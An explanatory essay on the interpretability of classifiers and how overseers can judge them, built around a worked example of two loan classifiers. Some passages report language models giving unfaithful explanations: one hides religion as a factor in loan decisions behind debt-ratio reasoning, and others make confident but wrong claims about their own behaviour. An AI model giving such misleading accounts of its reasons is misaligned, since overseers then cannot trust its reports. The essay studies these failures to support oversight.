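# Defining interpretability and using it to oversee classifiers

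## Classifiers, overseers and the limits of a test score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a bank's classifier sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to decline. Programmers can write the sorting rule by hand, but in most classifiers today, a training procedure fits the rule to past examples. That rule may consist of millions of numbers, and reading them reveals very little about why a particular applicant was approved or declined. Interpretability, also called explainability, is the study of how people can understand the decisions of such systems and how to build systems that are easier to understand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists credit scoring, medical diagnosis and hiring among the areas where the need for interpretability is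 urgent.

People want interpretability mostly because they need more from a classifier than a high test score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces this demand to a mismatch between what the test measures and the consequences of mistakes in the real world. In one of its examples, a hiring program should be legal and ethical as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to include ethics in the score.

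### What a held-out test establishes

Training starts from examples whose right answer somebody already knows. A lender has past loans, each with the applicant's details (the input, x) and a label (y) that records whether the borrower repaid. The classifier is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, and training looks for the values of θ that make the average error over the N examples as small as possible:

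$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The formula has no term for whether the classifier has good reasons for its output. A feature is any property of the input, or any quantity computed inside the model, that the classifier can use. Training will lead the classifier to use whatever features lower the average penalty.

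A classifier could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back at random and measure accuracy on those. Because the split is random, the two sets come from the same distribution, so the same kinds of case appear in both about equally often. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat the measured accuracy as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from that distribution. A classifier that is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases has a true accuracy of roughly 88 to 92 per cent, allowing for sampling error, but only on cases from that distribution.

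First, a test score is an average, so it can hide low accuracy on some groups. Waterbirds is a standard set of images in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training on this set gave only 57.3 per cent accuracy on the worst-served group, although such classifiers score high overall.

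The guarantee also doesn't establish which rule the classifier has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned position. It could also have classified the original pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass the held-out test, and shape is the right one only because of a person's prior idea of the task.

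### Two loan classifiers

Suppose a bank must choose between two loan classifiers. Classifier A approves anyone whose yearly income exceeds their yearly debt payments by at least £30,000. Classifier B ignores income and debt, and approves anyone whose postcode is on a list of districts where past borrowers mostly repaid. On the bank's 1,000 test applications, A and B give the same answers, because every applicant from a listed district meets A's threshold and no other applicant does. Both are right about the same 900 people and wrong about the other 100. In this idealised case, any score computed from the 1,000 answers, including accuracy, will be the same for both classifiers.

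Now let four new people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Debt payments | District | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | £52,000 | £6,000 | listed | approve | approve |
| Baker | £19,000 | £5,000 | not listed | decline | decline |
| Clarke, an engineer who moved somewhere cheap | £58,000 | £4,000 | not listed | approve | decline |
| Doyle, a student renting a room somewhere expensive | £16,000 | £7,000 | listed | decline | approve |

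Adams and Baker resemble the people in the test data. Clarke and Doyle do not, and A and B give different answers for them. How much this matters to the bank depends on the share of new applicants who are like Clarke and Doyle, which we can call d. There are only two possible answers, so wherever A and B differ, exactly one of them is right. If A keeps its 90 per cent accuracy on both kinds of applicant, B's accuracy is 0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d, or 0.9 − 0.8d. When three applicants in ten break the old pattern, B is right 66 per cent of the time. When half of them do, B is right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

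Researchers call such a change between the test data and the data in use a distribution shift. The bank could cause one by opening branches in another city. Applicants can also cause one, and this can affect A too. Lipton notes that people improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which changes their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

The collapse of B is a made-up numerical example, but *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar one with real breast scans. In the training data, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic strength of 1.5 tesla, and every image without one came from a 3 tesla scanner. Two standard networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on validation images arranged the same way. On 150 randomly chosen patients, whose images did not follow this arrangement, accuracy was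 52 and 55 per cent, because the networks had learned to recognise the scanner. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern. According to the team, a person cannot tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so looking through the data would not have revealed the problem.

Scanner strength and B's postcode are spurious features: they go with the right answer in the available data without being a proper reason for it. The hard word there is "proper". *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such features in text classifiers, uses a formal definition on which a label y and an attribute value z are spuriously correlated when

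$$P(Y=y \mid Z=z) \neq P(Y=y),$$

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. But this holds of income and repayment just as it does of postcode and repayment. The formula picks out correlation, and somebody still has to decide which correlations a lender may use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide, and found them objecting to a feature on four different grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it will not hold up on new data, a human would not use it, or its use does social harm. Postcode could pass some of these and fail others. It might go on predicting repayment for decades and still be objectionable because it stands in for race.

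*UNMASK* distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a classifier's reliance on it. When Won and colleagues made the tumour label correlate perfectly with the patient's ethnicity or menopausal status, test accuracy fell only to about 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent or more for networks trained on randomly drawn patients. The networks relied on these correlations much less than they had on the correlation with the scanner.

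Chance can determine which rule a developer ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a case closer to A and B, in which two image classifiers were both highly accurate on a task involving glasses but relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones.

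*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that use available data to predict a classifier's accuracy on shifted data, and found that current methods fail where strong spurious correlations define the groups. The classifier with the better test score is also not always the safer one. In experiments on coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them anyway, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy once the link between colour and digit had weakened.

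### What an overseer can do, and on what grounds

An overseer must decide whether the bank uses A, B or neither. The overseer might be a risk committee, a loan officer or a public authority, as long as it has the power to act. Rejecting a classifier means deciding not to use it at all. Overriding it means departing from one of its predictions while keeping it in use. For example, if B declines Clarke, a loan officer might read the file and lend the money anyway, but that override doesn't help the next engineer from the same district. An overseer can also demand a change, such as requiring the developer to retrain B without postcodes.

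European law gives overseers several of these powers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools exist. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the large class of high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

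One example of a demand for change is the case of Earnest, an American student lender. In July 2025, as Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) recount, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a settlement of 2.5 million dollars over the company's lending models. One variable in them was the average rate of loan default associated with an applicant's college. Using it, like using B's postcode, means judging a person by where they have been. The state alleged that the models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under the settlement, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest must stop using the variable, but it may continue to use models. A human decision to override a classifier needs grounds as much as the classifier's own output does. The state also alleged, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports, that Earnest's staff often bypassed the models without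 clear standards, and often favoured applicants whose careers or education suggested a high future income.

Such grounds may come from an explanation of what the classifier relies on, or from the verdict of an external evaluator, a person or procedure outside the developer that tests whether the classifier meets a stated criterion, such as a standard of fairness between groups. An explanation that ranked postcode as the most important factor could lead the bank to reject B before anyone like Clarke applied, provided the explanation were true and the bank saw what was wrong with using postcodes. An evaluator does not need to know how B works, but does need the right queries, where a query is one input given to a classifier to see its output. An evaluator who looked only at answers to the original 1,000 applications would have to return the same verdict on A and B, whereas Clarke's application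 would distinguish them in one query.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. A *feature attribution* scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For B's refusal of Clarke, postcode should get the whole score and income zero. A *counterfactual* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with an address in a listed district, Clarke would have got the loan". A *rule* or *decision path* gives the conditions that led to the output, here "district not listed, therefore decline". A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images, which shades the regions where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for the exact image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

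The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough to be its own explanation for a given reader. Classifier A, for example, is one subtraction and one comparison. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. He adds that form alone is a poor guide to interpretability, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A readable model can also be a bad one. B, as described above, is as easy to read as A, which is why its fault is easy to see. If the postcode were one of several hundred inputs to a network, the overseer would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which might be inaccurate.

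### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) and how accurately it reflects what the model relies on (faithfulness). Readers of explanations tend to confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

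Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found an explanation of this sort in a lending task. They had language models decide 2,500 synthetic loan applications and write out their reasoning for each decision. They then made paired versions of an application that differed in only one respect. In one pair, which differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, declined one version and approved the other. The model called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern when it declined, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved, and it mentioned religion in neither case. Across all the applications, those that named a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses gave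 religion as a factor.

The effect is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their automatically written variations may sometimes have changed more than the one thing intended. The result should still worry an overseer because each explanation is perfectly reasonable when read alone, since loan officers are supposed to discuss debt ratios. Only the comparison between the two showed that something else had made the difference.

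Classifier B could come with an equally plausible explanation, such as "declined because income is too low relative to debts". This would fit every refusal in the 1,000 test applications but misstate how the classifier reached each one. Agreement with a classifier's outputs on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a reader's approval is no evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from the measurement of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

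Researchers use indirect tests instead. One is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Another, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned. The same paper also tested saliency methods on models trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed, and that the others produced much the same sensible-looking maps for a network that could do no better than guess. These tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and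 Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model could be faithful on every input, and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

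## What has been meant by interpretability, and why it is hard to pin down

An explanation can be completely faithful and still be useless to the person who receives it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out that a neural network can always be explained completely by revealing all its parameters and operations. A loan officer given a printout of these would understand the bank's decisions no better than before. Researchers use the word interpretability for what such an explanation lacks, but they have not agreed on what that is. When Lipton reviewed the field in 2016, he found many papers that called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He considered whether everyone shared a definition that nobody had written down, but concluded that the term was ill-defined.

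### The main definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They start from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and acknowledge that explanation still lacks a formal definition. Their definition of interpretability gives no way to tell whether a listener has understood, and it doesn't require the explanation to be true of the model. The false account of classifier B, that it declines people whose income is too low for their debts, would therefore meet the definition.

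Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This rules out the false account of B, because income did not cause its refusals. Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, since a justification argues that the decision was good and may leave out how anyone reached it. He draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. For example, pointing out that the animal has six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", although there is more to being a beetle than that. One decision can therefore have several correct explanations, depending on the alternative the questioner has in mind.

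*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", a definition that avoids the word "understand". Later surveys, such as *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), usually quote a looser version, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020) traces this wording to Kim and a textbook by Christoph Molnar. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) builds on the same idea and calls the human a "meta-predictor", a person who has learned a classifier's rules well enough to predict its output on new inputs.

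This definition is attractive because anyone can test it. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked people to assign a new image to one of two groups. Some participants first saw every image in both groups, while others saw only a selection. The researchers recorded the percentage of correct answers and the minutes spent per question. The study illustrates the definition but provides very little evidence, because it had only three participants, who answered 21 questions each.

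The drawback is that a person can predict a model without understanding it. A clerk might study B's answers to the bank's 1,000 test applications and conclude that B approves people whose income exceeds their debt payments by £30,000. The clerk would predict B perfectly for any applicant who resembles the test data, but would be entirely wrong about the cause of its decisions. B would be highly interpretable to this clerk under the prediction definition until someone like Clarke applied, but it would never be interpretable to the clerk under Miller's definition.

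Lipton doubts that the word names a single concept and offers a division instead. Its first branch is transparency, which means some understanding of how the model works, and he considers it at three levels:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a point in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
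- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton notes, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

The other branch, post-hoc interpretability, covers information about a trained model that is useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works, such as a written explanation or a list of similar past cases.

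In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what makes a model interpretable differs from one domain to another. She writes that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain. For example, a lender might require a score that can never fall when income rises.

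In most of her paper, Rudin argues for using such models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, she argues, and nobody would need the original, so any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which. Even an explanation that agrees closely with a model's predictions may not show how the model makes them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce those scores without using race at all. Rudin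 would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

Rudin's argument proves less than its wording suggests, because it shows only that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be right about everything. The explanation may still be right about the one decision a person asks about, and on Miller's account people seldom want the complete cause anyway. The more practical part of her case is that opaque models often predict no better than interpretable ones. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and she reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one. Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to data whose features already have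 a natural meaning, and concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing, and Miller does so explicitly. Others distinguish them but disagree about how. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors think a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, while others think every explainable model is interpretable but not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation.

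Rudin distinguishes interpretable models, which provide their own explanations, from "explainable" machine learning, which adds a second model to explain the first. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, keeps her distinction but denies that one has to choose between the two approaches. An interpretable model doesn't show everything about itself, such as which training examples influenced it most, and explanation methods can supply that information.

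*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the American standards agency NIST, draws on experimental psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

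Two proposals from 2026 distinguish interpretability from explainability in other ways. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability in terms of the model's structure, and explainability in terms of connecting that structure to what scientists already know. A model can therefore be interpretable but not explainable, as when a physicist can inspect what an image network has learned but cannot relate it to anything physical. They hold that any explainable model must also be interpretable, since one has to identify some part or behaviour of the model before relating it to anything. Zhong defines the terms by what people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct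 and communicate an account of it. For example, an analyst interprets the model and explains it to a customer, who then interprets the explanation, perhaps differently.

Here is how four of these usages apply to B's refusal of Clarke.

| | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | The officer reads B's rule directly | A second model imitates B and supplies reasons |
| Broniatowski | "Clarke should try another lender" | "The postcode is not on the list" |
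| Gambhir and colleagues | "The postcode is not on the list" | What the list has to do with repayment |
| Zhong | What the officer, or Clarke, makes of the refusal | The letter in which the officer accounts for it |

The sentence about the postcode is an explanation by Broniatowski's definition and an interpretation by the definition Gambhir and colleagues use. No experiment could settle who is right, because they are choosing how to use words. But knowing how a model reaches its output is different from knowing whether that way of reaching it makes sense, and an overseer who means to reject B needs to know both.

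### Four hard cases

Suppose one loan classifier adds up 10,000 weighted inputs and declines anyone whose total falls below a threshold. Another is a small neural network with five inputs and three hidden units, each of which adds up the weighted inputs and passes the total on only if it is positive. A person working by hand at five seconds a step needs about 28 hours to run the linear model once, but only a little over three minutes to run the network, which takes 40 steps. The network is therefore far more interpretable by the standard of simulatability. The linear model is more interpretable by decomposability, provided its 10,000 inputs are themselves meaningful, because each weight belongs to one input, while each hidden unit in the network mixes all five. The linear model is also more interpretable by algorithmic transparency. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more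 interpretable than deep networks.

An officer using the linear model can cite the few inputs that contributed most to a decision instead of the whole sum. That may satisfy Miller's definition, but it allows reliable prediction only if the thousands of remaining inputs seldom change the decision. Single weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

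A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer. In a tree 40 levels deep, one applicant meets at most 40 questions, which again takes a person a little over three minutes. But a full tree of that depth would have about a trillion endpoints. A trained tree would have far fewer, though perhaps still tens of thousands, because the training data would run out. For this reason Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A loan officer considering whether to override one refusal can follow a single path, but a risk committee deciding whether to reject the tree would have to check every branch, since any of them could contain a question about postcodes.

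The rule "decline if V12 is greater than 0.4" is very short, but its input is unreadable. Anyone who has the value of V12 can run the rule and predict its decision. It still fails decomposability, which Lipton says rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Leblanc similarly requires features to be meaningful, so a postal code counts as a feature but a pixel does not. This case is a strong reason for an overseer not to define interpretability as the ability to predict a model's decisions. If V12 were 1 for unlisted districts and 0 for listed ones, it would be classifier B, and the overseer could predict every decision without finding out that the rule used postcodes.

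The last case is a human expert, such as a loan officer with thirty years' experience who gives sensible reasons for each decision. Nobody can step through the officer's brain or say what its parts mean. Lipton observes that people have none of the forms of transparency and may decide by one process and explain by another. Yet *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) says that dismissing human explanations altogether "tramples on common sense". People can relate their actions to a broad knowledge of how the world works. The paper finds a linear model nearly the opposite of a person, because the model is simple but does not show which facts about the world it depends on, whereas a person can explain this but is not simple.

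If those reasons make the officer interpretable, a language model that writes fluent reasons for its loan decisions would seem to be interpretable too, including the one in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment that never mentioned religion. Lipton points to the same failing in people. Journalists and social scientists have shown that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

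Several writers think these disagreements reflect more than the field's careless use of the word "interpretability", but they give different reasons.

### Understanding depends on the reader

Broniatowski tells designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" The psychological studies he reviews find that people differ systematically, partly by skill and personality, in how much they rely on detailed explanations and how much on the general meaning. Leblanc goes further and calls interpretability an opinion, since two judges can form completely different ideas of how the same model works. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) questions the assumption of a single reader. The practitioners it studied described interpretability as the continuing result of negotiations between people in an organisation.

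But something can be relative to a person without being a matter of opinion. Whether a letter is legible depends on the languages its reader knows, yet we can test whether a given reader can read it. Leblanc's two judges may both feel that they understand B, but if one predicts that B will decline Clarke and the other predicts an approval, their opinions are not equally good. It is sensible to name the reader in the definition and accept that findings about one group may not hold for another. This is easier in oversight than elsewhere, because the overseer is usually a particular committee or official whose training one can find out.

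### It depends on the purpose

Even one reader needs different things at different times. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish knowing the general patterns a model relies on, which helps in looking for bias, from knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as a refused loan. They also note that a doctor at a bedside has little time, while a scientist may spend days on a model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and Kim used people's performance to guide the choice of a model. Different proxies for interpretability did best on different datasets, which suggests that no single proxy suits every task.

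Lipton's remedy is to attach a specific definition to every claim of interpretability and then show that the model meets it. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope for something more general. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell measures how well people did that task with that method. A statistical analysis might then reveal a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation. Interpretability would then be several measurable properties, each important for certain tasks. Filling the table would take an enormous amount of work, since even 20 tasks and 20 methods make 400 cells, and each requires a test in a real application.

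### It belongs to the way a function is written

Classifier A is one subtraction and one comparison. A programmer could rewrite it as a network of thousands of units whose effects mostly cancel out, and the network would give the same answer for every possible applicant. Only the original would be readable, but comparing the two versions' outputs would not reveal this. Gambhir and colleagues accordingly call interpretability primarily a feature of a model's form, and remark that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Secrecy can also make a model unreadable without changing its outputs, and Rudin counts a proprietary formula as a black box even if it is simple.

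*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of a model's form, using a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features, with or without its weights. The researchers chose flats for which the rounded predictions were the same in every condition. People who saw the two-feature version with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even people who saw no weights at all. The model was not a classifier, but the point carries over to classifiers.

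One could still define interpretability as a property of the function by judging each function on its clearest version. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability with description length, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A would then be interpretable even if someone had written it badly. But no general procedure finds the shortest program, and a readable version that nobody has found doesn't help a bank that has only the network. Still, an overseer who has reason to think a short version exists can refuse the network and ask the developer for something like Rudin's three rules.

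### Nobody can observe it directly

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a latent property that nobody can manipulate or measure directly. Designers can vary things that may affect it, such as the number of features, and experimenters can measure things it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's outputs or catch its errors. These measures are all proxies, and two of them can give conflicting results.

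In the experiment with the flats, the last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because each bathroom added $350,000. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. This happened with 1,250 participants and again with 750 new ones and lower prices. The two-feature display with visible weights was therefore the best for helping people predict the model's output, but seeing the weights made them worse at correcting this mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note that the flat was unusual, and the difference nearly vanished. They infer that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. An overseer cares more about catching errors than about predicting outputs, so testing how well people can simulate a model is not a safe substitute for testing how well they catch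 its errors.

Asking people which explanation they prefer has its own bias. *Explaining Explanations* cites Herman's warning that people tend to prefer simple descriptions, so relying on their judgments may produce persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

Interpretability cannot be observed directly, but scientists measure such latent properties all the time. Schools, for example, test reading ability in several ways and check the tests against each other. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to treat interpretability the same way, with three levels of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do a real task, such as loan officers looking for errors in actual files, and compares the explanations with ones that humans have written. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output.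 *Functionally grounded* evaluation replaces people with a formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, and includes mathematical definitions of interpretability. Such a quantity is meaningful only if experiments with people have already shown that it tracks what they can do.

### A simulatability experiment

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a large human-grounded test of Lipton's simulatability. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and kept the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers trained these models on invented data with two to five inputs, simple enough for every model to reach 100 per cent accuracy. Participants saw the tree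 as a flow chart, and for the other two models they filled in blanks that led them through each multiplication and addition.

After working out the model's answer for one input, each participant saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the new answer. This time they had no blanks to fill in, but the earlier working stayed on the screen for the regression and the network. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50 per cent on either task.

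| Correct answers out of 930 | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with the tree throughout. On the original input, the gap between logistic regression and the neural network was too small to count as evidence of a difference. On the changed input, people did clearly better with logistic regression, and their results with the network could be explained by chance. These results give grounds for ranking the regression above the network if interpretability means being able to foresee the effect of a small change, but not if it means being able to run the model.

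Slack and colleagues suggest that the tie may have arisen because they presented the two models in nearly identical ways, which fits the argument about form. The blanks also let participants get the original input right by careful arithmetic without learning what the network relied on, and the sharp drop in correct answers on the changed input suggests that many did. The percentages also overstate how many participants could simulate each of the three models. If everyone who failed to work out an answer guessed, then only about 20 per cent of participants simulated the network, and 54 per cent the tree.

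The researchers also tested a functionally grounded proxy, the number of operations a model performs on an input. People took longer as the count rose, sometimes more than half an hour for a neural network, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Slack and colleagues describe earlier studies with 900 participants, which likewise found that more complicated rule sets slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate. Operation count therefore seems a fair proxy for effort but a doubtful one for accuracy. Slack and colleagues tentatively put the most people can manage at around 100 operations. Their method counts about three operations for each level of a tree, so the tree 40 levels deep would need roughly 120. However, they based the limit only on their largest neural networks, so it may not apply to trees.

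### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and researchers now often use a language model as the reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. Let x be an input, y the model's answer to it, e an explanation of that answer, and x′ a changed version of the input. A predictor P guesses the model's answer to x′ twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

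$$\hat{y}'_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}'_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy from the first guess to the second. This is better than measuring accuracy once, because a capable predictor may get many answers right without the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* computes a similar difference, using a separately trained predictor for each type of explanation. It treats the result as an approximation of usefulness to humans, citing earlier work that found the two to be correlated.

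Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the reader instead predicts the output for the input the explanation is about. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier used "counterfactual simulation" for a different task, in which a person says what would have to change for the output to change, so scores reported under that name may not be comparable.

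*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model acting as judge. That classification is right only if the test inputs are well chosen. The false account of B would raise a predictor's accuracy on applicants like those in the bank's test data, and only applicants like Clarke and Doyle would lower it. How the changed inputs are chosen therefore matters a great deal, and the paper compares several ways of generating them.

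Results from automated readers also depend on which reader is used. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had two language models explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, and tested the explanations on five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The models' original explanations did not help the simulators. After further training, the explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. An evaluator who used only a weak simulator would have recorded an improvement. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns.

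## Definitions by what a person can learn or predict

It is easier to measure whether an explanation has made a person better at a job than to observe whether they have understood it. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) based a mathematical definition of interpretability on this kind of improvement in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. The recipient of the explanation can be a human or a simple program, such as a linear model.

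### Delta-interpretability

Let M be the rule by which the recipient currently decides cases, and let H be the recipient's hypothesis class, the set of all rules the recipient could use. The expected error of M on the cases of interest is e(M). A procedure gives the recipient some information I, and the recipient then decides by a new rule, M(I). The procedure is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) if M(I) still belongs to H and

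$$e\big(M(I)\big) \le \delta \cdot e(M).$$

Suppose a loan clerk gets 30 per cent of files wrong, then 12 per cent after a consultant explains the bank's classifier. Since 0.12 divided by 0.30 is 0.4, the consultant's procedure is 0.4-interpretable for this clerk. If the clerk's error had risen to 36 per cent, δ would be 1.2. A 0.4-interpretable procedure is also 0.5-interpretable, because the definition only requires the new error to be at most δ times the old one, so the smallest δ that meets this condition is the one worth reporting.

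The condition on H prevents the consultant from cheating by replacing the clerk with a neural network and reporting a huge improvement. It also requires information that the recipient can use. For example, a linear model can learn which features to count and how heavily to weight them, but it can't use advice about how two features interact.

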